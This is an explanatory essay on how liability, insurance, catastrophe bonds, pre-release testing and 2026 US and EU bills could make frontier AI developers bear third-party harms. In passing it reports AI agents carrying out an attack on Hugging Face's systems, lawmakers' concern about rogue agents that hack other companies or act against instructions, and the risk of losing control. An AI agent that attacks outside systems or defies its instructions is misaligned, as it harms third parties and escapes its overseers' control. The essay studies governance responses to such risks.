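Suppose a model would earn its developer $50 million but cause $200 million in expected harm if released without safety work. Standard tests cost $10 million and reduce the expected harm to $80 million. A new precaution costs another $15 million and reduces the expected harm further, to $20 million, but courts treat only the standard tests as reasonable care.

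| Developer's choice | Its gain under negligence | Its gain under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Release with no safety work | −$150 million | −$150 million |
| Release after standard tests | $40 million | −$40 million |
| Release after tests and the new precaution | $25 million | $5 million |
| Do not release | $0 | $0 |

If nobody else gains or loses, the last column is also the net gain to society. Under negligence, the developer runs the standard tests and leaves outsiders with $80 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, it also takes the new precaution, and it would not release the model if that precaution didn't exist.

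Strict liability can also block a release that would benefit society. If the new precaution did not exist but the model gave outsiders $60 million of benefits, society would gain $20 million from its release, but the developer would still lose $40 million. In a piece also published by the Institute for Law & AI, Weil responds to the objection that strict liability would inhibit innovation by arguing that it only makes developers pay for harm they cause. That argument is weaker when outsiders get much of the benefit, as in this example.

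US courts reserve strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and risky even when people are careful. Using a chatbot is now common but training a frontier model is not, so it is hard to predict what a court would decide. Legislatures could settle the matter. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on extreme AI risks, has drafted a model state bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control.

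### A $5 trillion harm and an $800 billion company

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the harm it causes. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an illustration by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Somebody uses an Anthropic model in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, but Anthropic is worth only $800 billion. Suppose the chance of such an attack is 0.1%.

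| | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the attack happens | $5 trillion | $800 billion |
| Expected loss | $5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Value of a precaution that halves the chance | $2.5 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Value of a precaution that limits the damage to $1 trillion | $4 billion | $0 |

The developer would refuse to pay $1 billion to halve the chance, although doing so would be worth $2.5 billion to society. The problem is worse in the last row, because a $1 trillion loss bankrupts the company just as surely as a $5 trillion one. Weil points out that a company has no financial reason to limit harm beyond the amount that would bankrupt it.

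Ball says companies have "little incentive" to avoid such disasters. Baker thinks this is too vague, because the incentive is large but smaller than it should be. In Baker's example, the chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000, and the company can lose only $400 billion because much of its market value is goodwill that would vanish in a crisis. The first dollars spent on safety do the most good, so the company still spends $13.3 million, compared with the $35.2 million that would be best for society. In Baker's model, spending the other $22 million would remove more than nine-tenths of the remaining expected damage.

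The shortfall adds to the hazard externality described earlier. Switching from negligence to strict liability cannot fix the shortfall, because under either rule a company can't pay money it doesn't have.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. They would owe punitive damages, on top of compensation, for smaller accidents in which they risked a harm too large for anyone to pay for.

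In the example above, the developer ignores $4.2 billion of the expected loss (0.1% of $4.2 trillion). Suppose the same flaw also has a 10% chance of causing a near miss that does $100 million of damage. If a court adds $42 billion of punitive damages after a near miss, the developer expects to pay $4.2 billion in punitive damages (10% × $42 billion), which equals the loss it ignores. A precaution that halves both chances then saves the developer $2.1 billion in punitive damages and $0.4 billion in other losses, and the total of $2.5 billion equals the precaution's value to society.

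This works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If the chance of a near miss were 0.5%, the damages would have to be $840 billion, more than the company is worth.

A developer might also prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. In the example, that would save it $4.2 billion and leave the public in as much danger as before, with less warning. Weil acknowledges this problem and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. A court would need good technical evidence to apply that test.

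A court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. If the true chance were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the right award would be $4.2 billion instead of $42 billion, and expert witnesses could easily disagree by a factor of ten. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and an award of $42 billion for $100 million of damage would be 420 times. Legislation might not be able to override that limit, which rests on the Constitution.

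The attack by a group of AI agents on Hugging Face's systems is the sort of case Weil has in mind. OpenAI reported that its agents were involved, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The damage was small, but a court could ask whether the safeguards that would have stopped the attack would also make a much larger one less likely.

### Compulsory insurance

Governments make drivers buy insurance so that victims can collect from people with no savings. Weil's framework would also set insurance requirements for AI, which would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College (2026) notice for one of his talks. An insurer that might have to pay has reason to inspect the developer and charge it more if its safety work is poor. But if the insurer can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, it will charge both the same, and insurance will weaken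 developers' incentive to be careful.

Compulsory insurance also depends on courts holding companies liable. Without that, premiums will stop reflecting risk, according to another commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. An insurer that expects no successful claims will sell a reckless developer a cheap policy.

Insurers have been trying to limit their exposure to AI. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. A small business without coverage may be unable to compensate a bystander it harms, so an exclusion can create the judgment-proof problem even for harms of a few million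 dollars.

The exclusions show that insurers find AI claims hard to predict, but not that the expected harm is large. Some insurers do sell cover for AI errors. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.006% of the damage in Ball's illustration.

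### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer can't pay for a catastrophe, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. The proposal is based on the state funds through which US insurance companies pay the customers of an insurer that fails.

Suppose five developers, each worth $800 billion, share liability for a $5 trillion loss. Together they can pay $4 trillion of it. A 0.1% risk that one developer causes the loss then costs each of the five $0.8 billion on average, and a precaution that halves the risk saves each of them $0.4 billion. If the precaution costs $1 billion, the developer still won't buy it alone. But its four rivals would together gain $1.6 billion from it, so they have reason to pay for it or to insist on it. Coase described this kind of bargain, and it is more realistic here than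 with ten million victims, because only five companies are involved and they already watch one another closely.

The bargain could still fail, because rivals would need to examine one another's safety work and each might leave the others to pay for precautions. Friedman suggests safety agreements, outside audits and an explicit exemption from competition law.

Developers might also take more risks if they expect rivals to pay. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the responsible company pay until it has nothing left, but he worries about bankrupting a company that is well placed to limit further damage. He would also charge riskier companies a larger share, judging risk by measures such as computing power, model size and revenue. These are poor measures of care, because two developers of the same size would owe the same amount even if one had much better safeguards. Like insurance, the scheme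 has little effect if courts rarely find the responsible company liable.

### Catastrophe bonds

Reti and Weil propose investors as another source of money in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). They argue that ordinary insurers can't cover extreme AI risks because there is no stable record of past losses and a single disaster could exceed any insurer's capital. Investors already take on comparable risks from hurricanes and earthquakes by buying catastrophe bonds.

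An AI developer would set up a separate legal entity to hold money from investors in safe assets. Each year the developer would pay the investors a fee. If a defined disaster happened, the entity would pay out some or all of the money and the investors would lose it. The fee would rise or fall with an independent rating of the developer's safety practices.

Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and, because investors know so little about the risk, a risk premium of four to six times that loss. The annual fee would then be 10% to 14% of the money held. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think this could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

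The savings from a better safety rating are too small to solve the judgment-proof problem. A developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year if a better rating cut its fee from 14% to 10%, but in Ball's illustration the developer undervalues a precaution by $2.1 billion. The ratings and audits might be more useful than the cover, since regulators, customers and courts could use them too.

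Defining when the bond should pay is also hard. A court judgment would be an accurate trigger but a slow one. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow quick payment but might not correspond to real harm. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses would avoid disputes over blame, but the payout would depend less on each developer's own safety. Reti and Weil say that if nobody bought the bonds, it might mean the risk is higher than developers assume. It might equally mean that investors did not know how to price the risk.

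### Proof, several causes and misuse

Liability makes developers pay only for harm that victims can prove. If victims of AI-assisted fraud can identify the model used in one case out of four, a developer that fully compensates each proven loss pays for a quarter of the total harm. Courts could correct this by awarding four times the loss in each proven case, but they would have to know what share of cases goes unproven.

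US courts normally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. This works badly when AI adds to a danger that already existed. Suppose a model raises the number of successful attacks on hospitals from 100 a year to 150, and nobody can tell which attacks depended on it. The chance that the model caused any particular attack is one in three, so every hospital loses in court and the developer pays for none of the 50 extra attacks. If the total rose to 250, the chance would be 60%. Every hospital would win, and the developer would pay for 100 attacks that would have happened anyway. Making the developer pay one third of each loss in the first case and 60% in the second would give the right total, but somebody would have to estimate those shares.

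When several companies contribute to the same harm, joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole amount from any of them. A product liability bill drafted by the Future of Life Institute would apply this rule to the chain of companies behind a frontier model, and would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had substantially altered the model. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes a Senate bill that would treat deployers as developers if they substantially modify a product or intentionally misuse it. Joint and several liability helps victims when one company is bankrupt, but it can leave the richest company paying for mistakes it could not have prevented.

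Criminals rarely have the money to compensate their victims, which is an argument for holding the developer liable. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of its strict liability bill, a developer that releases a model's weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, even from versions that other people had modified. Deployers and users would be exempt from this liability, though they could still face ordinary negligence claims. The rule would make a developer think about misuse before an irreversible release. It would also give deployers less reason to take precautions that only they can take, such as limiting what a model can do inside a power station.

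Economists have found no general rule for who should pay when a product's user harms someone else. Hay and Spier (2005) studied cases where the user cannot afford to compensate the victim fully. They showed that making the manufacturer pay the remainder can be best, but that holding only the user liable may be better when users differ a lot. A developer that raises its price to cover misuse makes careful customers pay for harm done by careless ones.

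### Whether liability slows innovation

The best-known evidence that liability can reduce innovation comes from medical implants. In 1990, Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied the material. Other suppliers saw they could face similar lawsuits, and many stopped selling to implant makers.

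*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared US patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. It left out jaw and breast implants, the products in the lawsuits. Patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. It also fell relative to implant patents held by foreign companies, which had better access to foreign suppliers, so a general loss of demand for implants probably does not explain the decline. In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers that did not design or make the implants from liability, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

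Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. They do not subtract the benefit of fewer injuries, so the figure does not show that liability did more harm than good.

The suppliers' own research did not suffer, because implants were a small part of their business. The same could happen in AI. Suppose a frontier developer earns $5 million a year from start-ups that make surgical robots and expects to pay $8 million a year for accidents involving them. It will stop selling to those start-ups, even if the robots are worth $100 million to patients, but it is unlikely to stop selling AI altogether. Open-weight models may be the closest parallel, since a developer that gives a model away earns little from it directly and could avoid the liability by not releasing it.

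Galasso and Luo, however, cite two earlier studies in which greater liability risk was associated with more research spending or patenting, perhaps because companies invested in safer products. A later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Companies facing mass lawsuits introduced about 40% fewer new products in the affected categories while the cases lasted, typically seven years. Their patenting did not fall, new product introductions recovered afterwards, and the later devices caused fewer and less severe injuries.

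Most of this evidence concerns medical products, which mainly injure patients rather than third parties. It gives no reliable estimate of how much liability would slow AI. It does suggest that uncertainty about which company must pay can be particularly damaging, and that a law can reduce the damage by clearly defining when a supplier is responsible.

### Lawsuits and bills in 2026

Most lawsuits over injuries from chatbots concern harm to users. Reti and Weil note that seven families sued AI developers in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has industry-leading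 protections for young people.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The plaintiffs want a California court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

| Alleged harm | Who bears it | Type of problem |
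|---|---|---|
| Delusions, dangerous medical advice and suicide | Mainly users, but also their families | Hidden defect or internality, with an external cost to families |
| Violence that a chatbot assisted or failed to discourage | The user's victims | External cost |
| A future catastrophe | Almost everyone | Mostly an external cost |

The states' case is therefore mainly about consumer protection, and only the claims about violence clearly involve harm to third parties. The nonprofits' case is mostly about third parties, but the nonprofits seek a court order instead of compensation. An order could take effect before any harm occurred, so it would avoid the judgment-proof problem. But a judge would have to weigh the risks of frontier AI against its benefits, with less technical help than a regulator would have.

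The Trump administration has also embraced liability. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, told developers to stop pretending that they need a "regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability" (quoted in Talking Points Memo, *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, 2026). Existing law might be enough for many ordinary accidents, but it can't deter a harm several times larger than the company's value. It may also have gaps for smaller harms. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports experts' warnings that US law may not cover AI agents that act against their instructions. Europe has a similar debate because the European Union withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the liability gaps.

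Several bills in Congress would fill the gap in the United States. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 instead offered developers a shield from some lawsuits if they disclosed more about their models (VentureBeat, 2025), although disclosure helps customers more than bystanders.

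The draft SAFE AI Act, by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, includes a clause aimed directly at external costs. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, say it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That seems to cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but probably not a fraudster's deliberate use of a model, since the model would be doing what its user intended. If a model did $5 trillion of damage, the developer would owe victims far more money than it had under this clause, so preventing a harm of that size would depend on the draft's safety requirements.

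## Testing, approval and limits set by law

A tax or a damages award puts a price on harm and lets the developer decide how to respond. A direct rule requires the developer to test a model, wait for approval or stay below a limit. Economists usually prefer prices because companies know their own costs better than officials do, but accept that rules sometimes work better.

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares the two approaches on four points, two of which favour liability. Companies usually know more than officials about the risks of their own products, and courts act only after an accident, while inspectors have to check everyone. Regulation does better when a company couldn't pay for the harm, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully.

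Frontier AI meets both of Shavell's conditions for regulation, and inspection costs less than usual because there are few developers. Developers still know their models best, but they can be too optimistic about what those models will do to other people.

### When the developer is more optimistic than the regulator

Guerreiro and colleagues, whose paper treats Project Glasswing as a voluntary trial, model this kind of optimism.

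1. A developer can release a model in two periods. Each user does a little harm to everyone, so total harm grows with the number of users.
2. Nobody knows at first how large the harm is. Releasing the model to a few people may reveal it, and a bigger test is more likely to do so.
3. The developer expects less harm than society does, and the regulator cannot observe what the developer really believes.
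4. The developer can withdraw the model after the first period.

Suppose a model is worth $50 a year to each of a million people, and the developer charges each of them the full $50. If the model is harmful, each user does $2,250 of harm a year to others. Society puts the chance that it is harmful at 20%, and the developer puts it at 2%. A test on 100,000 people would certainly reveal the harm. For a smaller test, the chance of revealing it is the square root of the number of people tested divided by 100,000, so a test on 25,000 people has a 50% chance of revealing the harm.

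Each user causes $450 of expected harm a year by society's estimate, $400 more than the model is worth to that user. The table uses this estimate and gives both years equal weight.

| Policy | What the developer does | Expected gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| None | Releases to everyone and never withdraws | −$800 million |
| Liability for actual harm | Releases to everyone, then withdraws if the model is harmful | −$360 million |
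| Tax equal to society's estimate of the harm | Tests on about 37,500 people | +$9.5 million |
| Test limited to 25,000 people, then approval or withdrawal | Tests on 25,000 people | +$10 million |

Liability fails because the developer expects to pay only $45 in damages per user, less than the $50 it earns, so it releases the model and stops only after a year of harm. The $450 tax prevents full release, but the developer is 98% sure that the model will pass the test, so it overvalues the test and exposes too many people.

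A tax of $540 would lead this developer to choose the right test. A developer with different beliefs would need a different tax rate, and every developer would claim to be pessimistic to get a lower rate. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend a two-stage rule. The regulator first allows either full release or a limited test, and then uses the results to approve the model or order its withdrawal.

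The paper's summary, that taxes fail to reach the best outcome, is true but can mislead readers about how far they fall short. In this example, the tax on expected harm comes within $0.5 million of the best result, while liability misses it by $370 million. The paper also shows that a tax that jumps at the limit, taking all the revenue from sales beyond it, would work as well as the rule. Its argument is strongest against relying on liability alone, and becomes stronger if the developer can't pay for the harm.

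### What the regulator has to know

To apply the two-stage rule, the regulator needs estimates of the model's value to users, the chance and size of the harm, and how much a test of a given size would reveal. The regulator must also see the test results and be able to stop a release, but it doesn't need to know what the developer believes. A regulator that set the tax on expected harm would need most of the same information.

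The paper evaluates every policy using society's beliefs, which could be wrong. If the true chance of harm in the example were 2%, as the developer believes, full release under liability would be worth $54 million and the two-stage rule only about $25 million. This is partly because half the tests reveal nothing, and the regulator then withholds a model that is probably safe. The rule would cost society $29 million if the developer were right and save it $370 million if society were right, so it has the higher expected value unless the developer is more than about 93% likely to be right. With a less harmful model, full release could easily be the better policy.

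A limited test also has to be able to reveal the harm. A trial with 25,000 users might show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but not how it would affect an election. If nobody can reverse a release, as with open weights, the best rule in the model is to allow the release when its expected value exceeds its expected harm.

The assumption that harm grows with the number of users fits fraud and misinformation better than catastrophe. A model that only the developer's staff use could still attack outside computer systems. Limiting sales would not prevent that, so a rule aimed at loss of control also has to cover use inside the company.

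### How policy writers made the case

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave an influential early version of the argument. They said guardrails were needed to keep innovation from imposing "excessive negative externalities on society". The paper's contributors included staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

"Frontier AI Regulation" bases its case for special rules on three features of frontier models: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and the abilities can spread quickly to other people. The paper proposes that governments set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce compliance, possibly through licences. It also suggests avoiding large jumps in capability from one model to the next, an early form of the speed limits that Congress is now considering.

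The three features explain why a regulator needs information before release, but not how much harm would be excessive. That depends on the benefits a rule would delay. The paper acknowledged that regulation could go too far and that its definition of frontier AI was too imprecise to use in law.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* bases its market-failure argument on competitive pressure, which can lead developers to spend too little on safety. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work, while those that wait may act too late. A limited test is one way to get evidence without waiting for widespread harm.

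This argument did not lead lawmakers straight to licensing. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that combined safety duties with liability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that several state bills then shifted from liability towards transparency. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI had openly supported licensing, and describes a later consensus around publishing safety frameworks, which explain how a developer assesses and reduces risks.

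### The laws in Europe, California and New York

| Law | Harm to third parties that it covers | Main duties of the largest developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Damage to health, safety, security, rights or society that can spread at scale | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
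| New York's RAISE Act | Similar catastrophic harm in one incident | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

None of the three makes a developer pay for the harm its model does to outsiders. SB 53 is mainly a reporting law. Developers write their own safety frameworks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of those frameworks. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. The fine is also tiny compared with the $20 billion a developer gained from speed in the earlier race example, so the law relies on publicity to change behaviour.

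The European Union can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that is $600 million. Developers must test their most capable models, but they do not need a regulator's approval before releasing one.

Guerreiro and colleagues say that the EU's approach closely resembles the policy they find best because it bans some uses and provides regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision. The resemblance is looser for frontier models because companies choose whether to enter a sandbox, whereas the regulator in the paper's theoretical model can order a test and decides what happens afterwards.

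The US state laws also exclude some large external costs. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, both laws define catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident. Ten million frauds that cost $150 each would do $1.5 billion of damage but would probably not count as one incident. An early federal draft dropped the single-incident condition. It also defined a critical safety incident without requiring actual harm, so developers would have had to report more near misses.

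The US government has also been acting without a new statute. Developers promised outside audits in the voluntary White House Accord, and the administration's Super Intelligence Force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, as Hashim and colleagues report. They describe the administration's current practice as, in effect, approval before release. Without a statute, this practice can change quickly, and developers have less legal certainty about what they must show.

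### Three federal bills

All three proposals before Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of tests and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Harm its sponsors emphasise | Who tests models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Threats to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meet government safety standards |
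| MONITOR Act | Rogue AI agents, and damage to the economy and national security | Independent organisations | Get approval before each release |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk | Independent organisations | Undergo independent checks, with no binding federal safety standards |

The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to making developers both reduce an external cost and pay for what remains, because it combines safety standards with liability for unintended harm to third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs's complaint that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems". The draft would require tests before a company uses a model internally as well as before it sells one.

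The draft is also the only one of the three that addresses speed directly. CAISI, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could require developers to stay within limits on capability growth or on inputs such as computing power. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues see timing as the draft's biggest problem, because most of these measures would start only after 18 months. The power to order an emergency halt would start almost immediately.

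Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to a traditional licence. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argues that Congress failed by letting social media companies regulate themselves, and he favours independent monitors inside AI companies. Requiring approval before release could prevent harm that a company could never pay for, but it would also delay safe models.

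The FRONTIER Act has moved towards the states since it was introduced. The July version set duties for developers according to their size, including audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains. A single national rule is cheaper to follow, but states cannot correct it if it is too weak.

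### OpenAI's proposed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They were concerned that humanity could lose control of its own future, a harm that would fall on almost everyone outside the company. Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, quotes the proposal's two principles, which are that the limits would evolve and that developers would have to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each one. Downes calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

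That criticism is fair if each developer judges its own safeguards, but it goes too far if an independent party judges them, because a developer whose safeguards were insufficient would have to stop. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits and that each commit not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Such a promise does not make anyone pay for harm, and a company that broke it would keep whatever lead it gained.

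Pachocki's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower score. In symbols,

perplexity = e^(average loss)

where the loss on each word is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A limit could say that no developer may go below a perplexity of 3 until it has passed certain safety tests.

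Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to work on shared measures but described three drawbacks of using loss. Developers measure loss after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because much of a model's skill at science and programming comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards successful work. Companies could also easily game the measure, and a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

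A perplexity limit has the same problem as a poor tax base. If two developers both stop at a perplexity of 3, and one then spends ten times as much as the other on reinforcement learning, they obey the same limit but may pose very different risks. A limit that combined perplexity with tests of dangerous abilities would be harder to evade, though officials would have more to check.

### What regulators don't know, and what they want

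Critics of regulation can accept that AI has large external costs and still oppose these laws. They argue mainly that officials have interests of their own and lack the knowledge to set good rules.

The two-stage rule depends on estimates that nobody has. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that a requirement to test before release constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. If five developers each released six models a year, the $10 million that CAISI could receive for fiscal 2026 would come to about $333,000 per model, even if CAISI spent it on nothing else. An overstretched agency might approve models it had barely examined, and the public might trust those models more than it should.

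Officials' incentives can also make them too cautious. People will blame a regulator for approving a model that then shuts down hospitals, but they are unlikely to blame it for blocking a model that would have helped find a new drug, because the patients who would have benefited never find out.

The US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve thalidomide, which injured more than 10,000 babies in other countries. A law passed in 1962 then required companies to prove that a new drug worked before selling it. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after the law, and estimated that patients lost more than they gained. Later research found that the productivity of drug development also fell in Britain, though less sharply, so the law probably caused only part of the US decline.

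Companies may try to turn the rules to their own advantage, which economists call regulatory capture. Schiff is glad that the biggest AI companies are "clamoring for regulation", but a critic could take it as a warning. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a developer earning $1 billion and 40% for one earning $50 million. Newcomers might give up, leaving the established companies with less competition.

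Exempting small companies reduces this burden. The early federal draft covered only developers with revenue above $50 million. But revenue is a poor measure of risk, since a small company that publishes the weights of a capable model could expose third parties to as much harm as a large company could.

Strict rules, like taxes, can also move work abroad. A country can apply its rules to every model sold there, but it cannot make developers sell there or stop its citizens from downloading foreign weights. US licensing would not have stopped the Chinese company Zhipu AI from publishing GLM-5.3. If a rule moves frontier research to a less careful country, it could increase the risk to everyone.

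### Private checks, preparation and resilience

Some critics want private organisations to do more of the checking of AI developers. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues in a quote published by Capitol Releases that fixed rules can't keep up with AI. He wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" that are accountable for real-world results. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers that volunteer. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

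Private bodies could hire specialists faster and update their standards more often than an agency could. But if developers choose and pay their verifiers, lenient verifiers may win more business. Ball's legal shield would also remove liability for some of the clearest external costs, such as fraud, so it would benefit outsiders only if certification prevented more harm than the threat of lawsuits does.

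Evidence from pollution audits suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked matters a great deal. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central pool and checked by a second measurement. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

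A government could copy this by charging frontier developers for audits and assigning the auditors itself. That would be better than telling each developer to hire its own auditor. AI audits would still be harder, because a chimney's emissions are easier to measure than a model's tendency to deceive. There are only about five frontier developers, so the Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing could be faster to set up and more independent than a private auditing industry built from nothing.

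Under another approach, called radical optionality, governments build the ability to act quickly but put off rules they may never need. They could hire experts, require incident reports and prepare emergency powers. This costs little if AI turns out to be safe, and it limits the damage from badly designed rules. It works only if officials notice the danger in time, so it still depends on developers sharing information now. It offers little protection against a catastrophe that comes without warning.

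Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change.

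Unlike rules for developers, resilience and minimum security standards protect people no matter which model an attacker uses. A hospital with good backups may also limit the loss from an attack more cheaply than the model's developer can.

Spending on resilience can be worthwhile and still be an external cost of AI development. Suppose frontier AI forces hospitals to spend $50 million on extra security, which prevents $200 million of damage. The $50 million is an external cost if the developers pay none of it. Some resilience, such as repairs to shared software, also needs public money because it is a public good. Resilience helps much less against a harm from which nobody could recover.

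### Comparing a flawed market with a flawed regulator

Harold Demsetz complained in 1969 that economists compared real markets with ideal governments, which he called the "nirvana approach". It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of comparing real governments with ideal markets.

Suppose developers would release 100 models, of which 95 are safe and five are dangerous. Each safe model is worth $1 billion to society. A regulator with ordinary failings catches three of the five dangerous models, wrongly blocks 10% of the safe ones, and delays the other safe ones long enough that they lose a tenth of their value. The table shows the total gain to society when each dangerous model does $30 billion of net harm, and when it does $5 billion.

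| | Harm of $30 billion each | Harm of $5 billion each |
|---|---|---|
| No regulator | −$55 billion | $70 billion |
| Perfect regulator | $95 billion | $95 billion |
| Regulator with ordinary failings | $17 billion | $67 billion |
| The same regulator, covering only the 20 most capable models | $14 billion | $79 billion |

The last row assumes that four of the five dangerous models are among the 20 most capable, and that the regulator catches 60% of those four on average.

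A perfect regulator does better than no regulator in both columns, whether the harm is severe or moderate. The existence of an externality can show only this much. A regulator with ordinary failings does much better than none when the harm is severe, but slightly worse when it is moderate. If only the most capable models need approval, that regulator provides slightly less protection in the severe case but does better than no regulator in the moderate one.

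The regulator's error rates matter as much as the size of the harm, and governments can change those rates. A deadline for each decision would reduce losses from delay. Government funding for tests would help officials catch more of the dangerous models without making newcomers pay. If the regulator published its reasons for each refusal, leaving out details that would help attackers, outsiders could see whether it was blocking safe models or favouring established companies.
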